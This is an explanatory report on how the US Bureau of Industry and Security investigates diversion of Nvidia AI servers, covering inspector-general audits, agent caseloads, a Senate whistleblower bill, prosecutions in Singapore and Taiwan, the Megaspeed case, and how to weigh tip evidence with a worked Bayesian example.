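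Follow-up was worse for the 94 checks that officers could not complete. Analysts never put 15 of the companies on the watch list, and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. One company went on the list 706 days after BIS closed the check. Another company ignored BIS's request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposed to be. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

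The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General also found that analysts had left supporting evidence out of IMS-R for 111 of the 157 checks, though they later produced additional documents for 79 of them. For seven checks, they could not find any documents, not even the officer's account of the visit. A supervisor who decides a rating without the photographs or shipping papers must rely on someone else's summary. If the officer in Johor photographed empty racks and the pictures stayed in an analyst's email, the next agent to investigate the buyer might never see them.

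According to the auditors, BIS analysts chose inspections by searching millions of shipping records by hand, using spreadsheets. One analyst looked back 12 months and another five years. A senior BIS official compared the work to looking for a needle in a haystack. A good tip, like the one from the technician in Johor, is so useful partly because it identifies the shipment to examine.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts*, released in June 2026, covered goods shipped to China and Hong Kong. BIS had approved 642 post-shipment checks there between fiscal 2020 and 2024, and 99 remained open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, analysts had failed to open leads in five cases and to put companies on the watch list in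 13. BIS managers did not know about the overdue checks until the auditors told them, and a supervisor partly blamed IMS-R, which cannot send reminders.

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the May audit. It declined to study what automated tools would cost because it was already working on them. It also refused to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should inspect, arguing that officers would rush their visits to meet a target. When the auditors criticised it for inspecting less than 1 percent of exports, BIS reasonably replied that most exports are outside its jurisdiction and many others, such as farm produce, pose little risk.

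In a weaker part of its reply, BIS claimed that the checks had proved effective because almost 20 percent were not favourable. In most of those cases, officers could not complete the visit. Only 38 of the 676 checks, or about 6 percent, found signs of a violation.

In its reply to the June audit, BIS accepted both recommendations but disputed the conclusion that it "has not taken adequate action" on China and Hong Kong. It pointed out that the auditors had looked at only one part of its enforcement and blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses. The objection to the wording is fair, but BIS did not deny that 23 inspections never happened.

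Neither audit was about AI chips in Malaysia, and both cover years before BIS's budget grew in 2026. They also examined inspections rather than tips, so the share of tips that BIS neglects could be higher or lower than 18 percent.

### When the servers appear to be there

Suppose instead that the officer counts 40 servers in Johor and gives a favourable rating. The technician may have been wrong, perhaps because they looked in the wrong hall or the servers arrived late. But the officer may also have seen the wrong machines.

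In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. BIS helped lead the investigation. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors substitute servers with genuine labels. The allegations are unproven, but any inspection that relies on counting boxes and reading labels could miss such a substitution.

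Even an honest inspection shows only what was in the building on one day. The company may have known for weeks that the officer was coming, and it can move the servers afterwards. The result is more reliable if the officer checks that the machines are running, that the serial numbers read electronically from their chips match the expected ones, and that the site uses enough electricity to run them. Forty DGX H100 servers would draw about 400 kilowatts at full power.

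According to Engadget, US officials in the Super Micro case argued that Nvidia should have noticed that the Thai buyer lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed for its orders. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans for growth were not a red flag.

Someone who works in the building can tell BIS what an inspector misses. The technician could say whether the 40 servers were there the week before the visit, whether anyone had connected them, and whether they were still there a week later. BIS should therefore call the technician again after a favourable check, before it closes the lead.

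### How a case ends

Warning letters are by far the most common formal outcome. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports that in fiscal 2025 it sent 455 of them and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions, and that its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions. Those convicted include people who smuggled guns to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela. Many of the cases began years earlier, so dividing these numbers by the number of tips received in a year would not give a success rate.

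If the agent can prove only that the servers are not in Johor, BIS may close the case or send the buyer a warning letter. To bring a civil charge, lawyers in the Office of Chief Counsel for Industry and Security would have to connect a particular company to a particular violation. The maximum civil fine for the 40 servers would be about $22.6 million. BIS's head of enforcement, Peters (2026), told a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that BIS can fine a company up to about $374,000 per violation even when twice the value of a small shipment is less than that.

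BIS could also seek to put the buyer on the Entity List. The End-User Review Committee, a group of officials from several departments, considers additions to the list, and a case can stall at this stage even after a good investigation. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that BIS had added nobody to the list since 9 October 2025 and had reportedly refused to add more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. It had made 465 additions in 2023. Commerce decided in November 2026 to resume additions. Warren's date implies a pause of about 13 months, whereas CBS News' sources described one of 18 months.

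BIS refers criminal cases to the Justice Department, where prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. They would want to know who arranged the onward shipment and what that person knew about the rules, which the technician probably cannot tell them.

BIS generally needs four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, so the technician in Johor might not learn the outcome until 2031. BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases on exports to Russia or Belarus that it opened in the period the auditors reviewed. The government normally has five years from the violation to bring charges, so a lead that sits untouched for two years uses up a large part of that time.

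### How many cases each agent has

Most figures on BIS's workload come from its funding requests, so BIS had a reason to make the load look heavy. The figures are also not entirely consistent, as one budget request gives an average of 26 cases per agent on one page and 23 on another. Even 23 is more than twice the 6 to 10 that BIS reports for agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations.

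The number of people BIS needs is less clear. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had not documented how it arrived at the staff numbers in its annual requests. BIS had last assessed the whole bureau's workload in 2016. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation to produce a new plan.

BIS has grown since then. Its 2026 funding is $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee, up from $191 million but well short of the $303 million it requested. The President signed the funding act on 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In July, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, reported that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, compared with 247 in 2024, and that 25 enforcement officials were stationed abroad, about twice as many as in 2025.

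BIS has not published a new average caseload. If all 52 extra positions went to agents and the number of cases stayed the same, the average would fall from 26 cases per agent to about 19. The actual drop is likely to be smaller, because some positions are for analysts and new agents need training.

Kessler told the House committee that enforcement staff still had more cases and leads than they could handle. For 2027 BIS wants 669 enforcement positions and 65 officials abroad. The request includes 290 more agents and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. It would also add 38 engineers to make licence determinations and testify in court, more than doubling the 33 technical staff who did that work in 2025.

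### Sixty days to judge a report

The whistleblower bill that the U.S. Senate passed would leave BIS much less freedom to ignore a tip. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report from an individual was credible. If BIS found the report credible, it would have to open a formal investigation, pursue it "with urgency" and finish it within a reasonable time.

Sixty days should be enough for BIS to judge the technician's report. It could call the technician, find the export filing and get the order file from the manufacturer. It might not have time to visit Johor, but it would not need a visit to decide that the report was credible.

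The duty to investigate could be much harder to meet, depending on how many reports arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects 660 a year, including voluntary self-disclosures. In *Voluntary Self-Disclosure of Violations of the EAR* (2023), which counted only self-disclosures, BIS expected 180 a year at 10 hours each. The difference suggests about 480 tips a year. BIS's current estimate of 1,870 hours is consistent with this, because 180 disclosures would take 1,800 hours, leaving about nine minutes for each tip, a plausible time for filling in a web form. The split is an inference, because companies may now disclose more or fewer violations than in 2023.

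The next table shows how more tips could affect the caseload. It assumes that half of all tips are credible, that BIS already investigates the credible ones, and that each investigation lasts four years. It starts from 3,900 open cases, or 26 for each of 150 agents. The last column adds the 290 agents BIS has requested for 2027.

| Tips a year | Extra investigations opened each year | Extra open cases after four years | Cases per agent with 150 agents | Cases per agent with 440 agents |
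|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 9 |
| 960 (double) | 240 | 960 | 32 | 11 |
| 4,800 (ten times) | 2,160 | 8,640 | 84 | 29 |

BIS could probably handle twice as many tips, especially with more staff. With ten times as many, each agent would have more cases than in 2025, even if Congress paid for every new agent. The caseload depends heavily on the share of tips that are credible. If only one in ten were credible, a tenfold rise would give 150 agents about 38 cases each instead of 84. But if BIS currently leaves some credible tips uninvestigated, the new duty would add cases even if the number of reports didn't rise.

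The first review takes far less staff time than an investigation. At four hours per report, 480 reports would occupy one person for a year, and 4,800 would occupy about ten. With 960 investigations open, BIS would send roughly 3,800 messages a year to update informants every 90 days, though most could be short because BIS may leave out anything that would compromise an investigation.

An overloaded BIS could comply with the bill without doing much more work. The bill does not define "credible" or "formal investigation", so BIS could demand stronger evidence before calling a report credible, or open an investigation and do very little with it. Demanding stronger evidence would put honest informants at risk of a ban, because BIS could ban anyone who had sent multiple reports that it judged not credible. A technician who had reported two vague suspicions might then be unable to submit a third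 report that included serial numbers.

A distributor's detailed tip about 400 servers would fall outside the legal duty, so it could wait while agents worked through weaker reports they were required to investigate.

Congress could avoid much of this by keeping the 60-day deadline but letting BIS choose which credible reports to investigate first, based on the number of chips, the strength of the evidence and whether the goods can still be recovered. BIS would have to record its reason for setting aside any credible report, and a supervisor would have to review the decision. This would make it harder for BIS to neglect a report, while still letting agents investigate a report of 40 missing servers before a report of one.

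## What happens when the evidence is in another country

A US agent investigating the 40 missing servers in Johor could read the export filing and the American manufacturer's order file without leaving the country, but the delivery log, the booking for the onward shipment and most of the witnesses would be in Malaysia. If the servers were then shipped through Indonesia or Hong Kong, more evidence would be there. The agent would need help from each government along the route, and each would want to know whether anyone had broken its own law.

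### Asking another government for help

American agents have no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore, so they cannot search an office, seize a server or make a witness answer questions. Even an end-use check depends on the host government's cooperation. A company may let them in, but one that has diverted chips has good reason to refuse.

Police forces share some information informally. An FBI agent can ask a Malaysian counterpart to find out who owns a company or whether its director has left the country. To get a search, bank records or a sworn statement that an American court will accept, the Justice Department normally has to send a formal request for mutual legal assistance. Officials in the other country review the request, and police or courts there then gather the evidence under local procedures. This often takes many months.

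Many treaties and national laws let a government refuse a foreign request for evidence if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law, a rule known as dual criminality. Re-exporting H100s without a US licence may not be a crime there. But smugglers who do this have often also forged an invoice, lied to customs or laundered money, which are crimes almost everywhere. A request about the forged invoice is more likely to succeed, and it is easier to write if a tip includes a copy of the invoice.

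American prosecutors can also get some evidence about foreign companies without help from abroad. They can obtain records from US suppliers and banks, and they can get a warrant for emails held by an American provider, even if the account holder is in Kuala Lumpur. If the technician in Johor knows which email address the buyer used, the address is worth including in the tip.

### The Singapore tip-off

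The clearest public example of a tip that worked comes from Singapore. AsiaOne reports that the authorities received an anonymous tip about servers that might contain Nvidia chips and were going to Malaysia, and possibly on to an unknown destination. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that police raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025. The next day, prosecutors charged three men with fraud.

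K Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, told journalists on 3 March that the tip had not come from any country and that the United States had made no request (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He did not say who sent the tip, when it arrived or what evidence came with it, so it is impossible to judge how much of the case the sender supplied and how much the police found themselves.

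Some later coverage, such as Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026), instead traces the case to a US investigation into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had evaded the chip controls, although the article also mentions the tip. Shanmugam had told reporters that the Singapore investigation was independent. His account is first-hand and more specific, so it is the better evidence of how the case began.

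### Charging the lie instead of the export

Singapore enforces multilateral export controls, but its foreign minister told Parliament that it has no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral ones. The US chip controls are unilateral, so sending a server abroad without an American licence is not in itself a crime in Singapore, although lying to a supplier to obtain the server can be.

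The fraud offence that Singapore prosecutors chose carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as a wilful violation of the US controls. They accused Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, two executives of the Aperia group of companies, of assuring Dell that its servers would go only to the authorised end user. On 6 March they added a similar charge over Super Micro, according to The Sun's *Singapore adds charges for two held in server fraud case*. By then the police had seized 42 phones, computers and other devices and asked for bank statements to trace the money.

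The third man, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them out. The case has since grown in stages.

| Date | Accused | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February and 6 March 2025 | Wei, Woon and Li | Lying to suppliers about who would use the servers |
| 2 April 2026 | Jenny Lim, Aperia's finance chief | Conspiring with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell |
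| 1 and 6 July 2026 | The same four people, three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life | More fraud, with Asus as another deceived supplier; money laundering by Wei, Woon and Lim; fraudulent trading by Li |
| 13 November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Buying 917 servers with reason to believe that Aperia had obtained them by fraud |

The July charges were the first against companies in the investigation. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Wei put about S$38 million in criminal proceeds towards a house worth about S$55 million. Police barred its sale and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. BIS would have struggled to freeze or seize any of this property from Washington.

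The November charges treat the servers as the proceeds of crime. If Aperia got them by lying to Dell, a company that bought them from Aperia with good reason to suspect the fraud may be guilty of money laundering. Superphi and NJ Global bought the 917 servers in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, and Shi faces one charge for each transaction.

Those sales could also help prove the original fraud. Aperia's executives allegedly told suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. If Aperia then sold the servers to other companies, that statement was false wherever the servers ended up, so prosecutors can try to prove the lie without tracing them to China. By contrast, an American prosecutor trying to prove an unlicensed re-export to China would need evidence that the servers went there, or that the people involved meant them to.

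Shanmugam described fraud as making false statements to induce someone to do what they otherwise would not have done. A defendant could therefore contest the charge by arguing that the supplier's sales staff knew about the resale, or would have sold the servers anyway. This means the suppliers' emails and their employees' testimony may matter a great deal.

### What Singapore still has to prove

No court has ruled on the allegations. Wei's lawyer called the charges mistaken, according to Infobae, and Shi's lawyer said Shi was cooperating with investigators. Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027, nearly two years after the first charges.

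The servers' final destination is also unknown. Shanmugam said in 2025 that there was some basis for assuming they had left Malaysia, but declined to speculate about where they went. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that neither country's investigation had found that the hardware reached China.

The authorities have not publicly established that every server contained a controlled chip. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the 917 servers were worth more than US$100 million and that officials do not claim all of them had Nvidia processors. If the total was close to US$100 million, the average price was about $109,000, well under half the price of the H100 servers in the Lui order. Many of the machines may have been less powerful, or someone may have understated their value.

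Shanmugam told reporters that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders". Singapore asked Malaysia where the servers went and asked the United States for documents about the suppliers. By November 2026 the home affairs ministry was publicly complaining about the American response. The Straits Times reported in *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) that Super Micro had provided "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 had produced little.

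Super Micro disputes this and says it has engaged with every request from Singapore, as The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* reports. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can respond to every request without handing over the emails the police most want. Singaporean and American officials discussed the matter in Washington on 12 and 13 November and agreed to keep talking, but announced no new help.

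The dispute is awkward for the United States, which asks other governments for this kind of assistance. Singapore acted on a tip about goods that American law controls, and it may need evidence from an American company to win convictions.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is much more contested. It reportedly bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026 (Malaysiakini, *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*). Authorities in at least four countries have looked into where its hardware went, but none has publicly found that the company broke the US controls.

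The US Commerce Department says it opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after "proactive monitoring" picked up suspicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). That wording suggests that BIS found the lead itself, although it doesn't rule out a tip. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, as part of a wider inquiry into false declarations about servers. The anonymous tip came before the raids that month, but the government has not said whether the tip mentioned Megaspeed.

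For several months, the US and Singaporean governments investigated Megaspeed separately. Singapore says it first learned of American interest in the company on 24 June 2025, when BIS inspected it. A tip about Megaspeed given to only one of the governments that spring might not have reached the other.

Megaspeed's chair, Alice Huang, was questioned on the day of the inspection, but no charges followed. In February 2026, after consulting prosecutors, Singapore's police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that she had made false declarations. They gave her a warning for understating her role in the company, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

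Deliveries worth more than $800 million followed Nvidia's decision to put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list. Server builders may have made some of them, since Nvidia's list may not stop a server builder from delivering chips it already has. Trade records seen by Reuters show that suppliers including Giga Computing, a subsidiary of the server builder Gigabyte, delivered Nvidia hardware to Megaspeed's Indonesian arm between 2024 and 2026, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026).

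### Empty racks in Indonesia

In early 2026 Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found server racks, apparently still packed, but no AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The newspaper's source, a senior Indonesian official who was not authorised to speak, said investigators believed much of the company's hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet.

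With the Indonesian government's cooperation, local officers could search the premises, which the FBI would have had no right to do alone. But the public evidence from the search comes from one anonymous official, and the police have not confirmed it. Megaspeed uses an office in South Jakarta and rents space in an industrial estate about 45 kilometres from the capital, so chips missing from one site could have been at the other. The racks would support a claim that the chips never went into service there, but supporting the claim about China would require flight records, customs papers or a witness.

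### Malaysia's answer and the company's

On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his ministry had not opened an investigation specifically into Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, because it lacked evidence of a violation. The ministry then clarified that it had not cleared either company and was checking with customs whether imported chips had left the country. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no indication so far that any had left.

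The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, added that the police had been investigating possible chip diversion through Malaysia since April 2025, following US allegations. He would not say whether they had found supporting evidence or whether Megaspeed was a target. Together, these statements mean that Malaysia has not publicly identified a breach of its own law, but they don't show that every chip is still in the country.

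Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls. It also says that inspections by American officials, Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no wrongdoing. On 12 November it announced that it had hired a US law firm to count its AI chips and assess its compliance. A complete count, matched to serial numbers and sales records, would be strong evidence in its favour. But the company has not disclosed how many chips it owns, what BIS examined or whether BIS found any violations.

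On 23 November, without waiting for the count, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, citing the risk that chips could reach unauthorised users, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a significant risk to US national security or foreign policy. It does not have to prove a past violation in court, so it can often list a company while the evidence for a prosecution is still abroad.

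The listed companies include Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which had lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix. Alibaba said Apex was listed in error and had never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because BIS had left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. However, Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. Since 19 November, shipments of those chips to Singapore and Malaysia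 have generally needed a licence, and BIS will now refuse licences for Megaspeed by default. On that reading, the listing still matters for advanced chips, and the missing designation mainly affects weaker ones.

### Malaysia's permit rule and the airport seizures

Malaysian law became more useful to investigators on 14 July 2025, when a permit rule for US-origin AI chips took effect. The rule covers exports and transit but not imports. A company can therefore bring 40 servers into Johor without a permit, but it needs one to send them on to Shenzhen.

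The permit rule helps with the dual-criminality problem. If the 40 servers left Malaysia in October 2026 without a permit, someone probably broke Malaysian law as well as American law, and the two governments could investigate the same shipment. The rule doesn't help with servers that left before it took effect, such as the 27 in the Lui case, which allegedly reached China by March 2024. For those, an investigator would have to look for a false declaration or some other offence.

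Customs officers made two large seizures at Kuala Lumpur International Airport in 2026. On 5 June they found 72 server units worth about $13 million, declared as computer components and due to be shipped onward without a permit. On 15 October they found the 30 servers mentioned earlier, worth more than $12 million, in the airport's free trade zone. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials suspect the same group was behind both shipments and have linked it to at least five cases.

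The October shipment had come from one Asian country and was on its way to another. Customs did not name either country, the type of chip or the intended recipient. China is an obvious guess for the destination, but officers could act without establishing it because they had the servers and papers that described them as something else. The police in Singapore have a much harder task, because they are trying to reconstruct sales that ended in February 2025.

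The customs director did not say what had led officers to either shipment. It could have been a tip, an X-ray, a routine inspection or a shipper's name from an earlier case. The earlier seizure may have led officers to the October shipment.

### Taiwan's indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* (2026) gives the fullest account of the alleged scheme, drawing on the prosecutors' statement.

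Nvidia had to approve each buyer, buyers had to promise not to resell, and an order of eight or more servers required a site inspection. The alleged organisers took control of a Japanese company and got it approved. A Super Micro employee told them what the review would involve, so they could prepare the right documents. A distributor provided the purchase money, which hid where the funds came from, and others made it look as if the servers were running in a Taiwanese data centre.

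Super Micro approved the sale of 130 servers, which it delivered in three batches in January and March 2026:

- All 66 servers in the first two batches went to China, 16 directly from Taiwan and 50 through Indonesia.
- Eight from the third batch went to China through Japan and Hong Kong.
- Taiwanese customs stopped the remaining 56 on their way to Japan.

Prosecutors calculate that the organisers made a profit of about $21.2 million on the 74 servers that got through, or roughly $287,000 per server. Each server was worth about $540,000. The two Super Micro employees allegedly received sales bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000. One of them allegedly learned later that the servers were going to China and took a share of the profits instead of reporting it.

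Taiwan's prosecutors are seeking five years in prison for the Nvidia manager for forgery and breach of trust, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. Like Singapore's fraud charges, these are ordinary local offences that do not depend on a US licence. But Singapore's prosecutors describe suppliers as the victims of lying customers, while Taiwan's accuse the suppliers' own employees of helping the customers lie. Breach of trust lets Taiwan's prosecutors charge an employee who acted against an employer's interests, even if no one deceived that employee.

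Taiwan has not accused Super Micro or Nvidia of wrongdoing. Super Micro says it is cooperating and is not a target, and Nvidia has promised to work with the authorities. No court has tested the charges. One of the two alleged organisers is still wanted, and evidence about the later stages of the route may be in Japan, Indonesia, Hong Kong or China.

Taiwan's prosecutors have gone further than Singapore's by alleging a route to China for each of the 74 servers. They had an advantage because the sales staff, the distributor, the supposed data centre and the 56 servers that customs stopped were all in Taiwan.

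The published accounts do not reveal what started the investigation. Customs may have stopped the 56 servers in a routine check and then traced them back to the people who sold them. Or investigators may already have been watching the group, perhaps after a tip, and told customs which shipment to hold.

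## How much a report proves

A report of diversion usually mixes things the reporter saw with things the reporter heard or worked out. The technician in Johor who tells BIS that 40 AI servers "went to China" has seen an empty server hall, and may have heard the rest from a delivery driver. The Senate's whistleblower bill would have BIS decide whether such a report is "credible", without defining the word. In ordinary use, the word covers four separate questions:

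- Was the reporter in a position to know?
- Is the reporter telling the truth?
- Does the conclusion follow from what the reporter saw?
- If the conclusion is right, did anyone break a rule?

### Four questions in one word

The technician's report is good evidence that the servers are missing but weak evidence that they reached China. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looked at well-known whistleblowers in 15 industries. At least 90 percent worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 90 percent understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. But the sample contains only reports that succeeded, so it can't show how often an insider's report is right. Outsiders can also recognise wrongdoing if the evidence is available and they can interpret it. Harry Markopolos, one of the few outsiders in the sample, was a financial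 analyst who worked out that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud.

A person can also be truthful about one thing and not another. Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had taken part in the wrongdoing. A bookkeeper who typed false end-user statements may describe the route accurately but play down their own role. The U.S. Senate bill would allow awards only for information submitted under penalty of perjury. That may discourage lies, but the technician could still sincerely swear that the servers are in China and be mistaken.

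An empty hall can have an innocent explanation, such as a late delivery. To test the technician's conclusion, an investigator has to consider other possible causes and look for evidence that helps tell them apart.

A reporter's conclusion can be correct even if there was no violation. An H200 in Shenzhen, for example, may have come from the United States under a licence. A reporter can also miss a violation. If a buyer's 40 servers are all in Johor but its parent company is Chinese, selling them without a licence was a violation, but a technician who checks only for missing servers would find nothing to report.

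BIS could record a separate answer to each question. If it gave only one verdict, it might judge a truthful person who twice misread an empty rack to be not credible, and that person could then face the ban that the Senate's bill allows.

### What each kind of evidence shows

The table compares the evidence that a chip report may contain. The last column lists records that someone other than the reporter holds.

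| Evidence | What it can show | How someone could forge or misread it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Which machine it is and, through the maker's records, who first bought it | A sticker moved from another machine; a genuine number with no sign of how the machine travelled | The maker's sales list, and the identity stored in the chip itself |
| Invoice | Who billed whom, for what and at what price | A copied template; a real order that the buyer later cancelled | The seller's own copy and the bank payment |
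| End-user statement | What the buyer promised about the user and the place | A lie, or a user who never heard of the order; an honest plan that changed later | A call to the named user, and its contract for rack space |
| Messages | What people told each other, and sometimes what they knew | A cropped screenshot or fake account; a joke or boast taken literally | The full conversation from the provider or another participant's phone |
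| Photograph | How a machine or room looked | An edited or AI-generated image; an old picture, or one of another site | The original file, the building's entry log, a visit |
| Shipping record | What the shipper declared, and where a consignment went | False contents; a transit airport mistaken for the destination | The carrier's tracking data and the customs entry at the other end |
| Power capacity | How many servers a site could run | A false site plan; a building under expansion, or servers in storage | The electricity contract and meter readings |
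| Hearsay | Who may have first-hand knowledge | An invented source; details that change with each retelling | The person who first told the story, and any record they relied on |

The serial number on a label identifies a machine only if nobody has moved the label. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking labels first and then confirming the result with "attestation", which relies on a secret key inside each advanced chip. The inspector's software sends the chip a random message, and the chip uses its key to produce a reply that a replica could not. The chip has to be switched on to reply, so the test would also have exposed the non-working replicas in the Super Micro case. According to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore check the identity of the people they meet as well as the machines.

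Software can also estimate where a running chip is. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a computer in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It therefore can't be in Shenzhen, which is more than 2,500 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler could distort the result by rerouting the traffic or taking control of the computer that does the timing, and the method doesn't work while a chip is in a crate.

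Avellar and Grunewald also propose a simpler test, in which BIS would pick a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby US embassy. If that chip arrived on time, it had probably been in the country all along.

A missing record can be as hard to interpret as a suspicious one, because US rules do not generally require a data centre to keep an inventory log of its chips. The lack of a delivery entry for the 40 servers strongly supports the technician's account if the site in Johor logs every delivery, but means little if the site keeps poor records.

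An end-user statement can be evidence of a violation even if nobody knows where the servers are now. The U.S. Code's *Penalties*, the section of the 2018 export-control law on punishments, prohibits false statements to US officials in connection with an export, whether made directly or through someone else. Suppose a reseller tells an American manufacturer that the servers are for Johor, knowing that they are not, and the manufacturer repeats this in its export filing. The reseller may have broken the law before the servers leave California. A witness who knows that the reseller never rented space in Johor could help prove this, even without knowing where the servers went.

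The email in the Lui case said that all 27 servers had gone to China. It connects the servers to China, which the purchase order and packing list do not. But the writer may have been repeating what someone else said, or may have had a reason to assure the Malaysian official who received it that the goods had left the country. The booking for the onward shipment would be a good way to check the claim. The indictment also cites bank records, according to the Los Angeles Times.

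### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something happened with the chance that it did not:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if diversion occurred than if it did not. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.

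Suppose that 2 percent of orders like the one in Johor end in diversion. The odds of diversion before any report are then 2 to 98, or about 0.02. Suppose also that a report like the technician's is 20 times as likely if the servers were diverted as if they were not. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives about 0.41, a probability of 29 percent.

The result seems low for such strong evidence because honest orders far outnumber diverted ones. Out of 1,000 similar orders, 20 end in diversion and 980 do not. If 40 percent of the diverted orders lead to a report, BIS receives 8 reports. If 2 percent of the honest orders do, it receives about 20 more. Of the roughly 28 reports in total, 8 would be right.

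Now suppose an agent finds an air waybill, the carrier's shipping document, for a similar consignment from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Assume this discovery is independent of the technician's report and 10 times as likely if the servers were diverted as if they were not. The odds of diversion rise to about 4.1 to 1, or a probability of about 80 percent.

A colleague of the technician then calls BIS to say that the servers are in China. If the colleague is only repeating the technician's story, the call would be about equally likely whether or not the story was true. The call's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and it adds almost nothing. If an agent who had not yet found the waybill mistook the call for independent evidence as strong as the first report, the agent's estimate would rise from 29 percent to 89 percent.

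If the colleague also went into the hall and saw the empty racks, it is less likely that the technician looked in the wrong room. But even two independent sightings add little evidence that the chips went to China, because both people would also have seen empty racks if the delivery was late.

Agents can look for a common source by asking each person how they know and by checking for shared mistakes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) order *Yuri I. Montgomery, Respondent; Final Decision and Order* (2010) describes a case in which the accused exporter submitted emails from two people that contained identical wording and grammatical errors. BIS argued that this cast doubt on the emails' authenticity.

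Evidence can also lower the probability of diversion. Suppose that, after the technician's report but before anyone finds the waybill, an inspector counts 40 servers in Johor. If inspectors get that result in 95 percent of honest cases but in 30 percent of diversions, because smugglers sometimes use replicas, the probability falls from 29 percent to about 11 percent. A reliable test confirming the chips' identities would lower it much further.

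The answer depends heavily on the starting figure, as the next table shows.

| Share of similar orders diverted | Probability after the report | Probability after the waybill as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 2 percent | 17 percent |
| 2 percent | 29 percent | 80 percent |
| 10 percent | 69 percent | 96 percent |

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of AI server orders that end in diversion, and that share surely varies by buyer. A new company with no website is a greater risk than an established cloud provider. The starting probability is therefore a judgement, as are the likelihood ratios. This makes the calculation more useful for deciding which leads to pursue, and for avoiding double counting, than for deciding whether someone is guilty.

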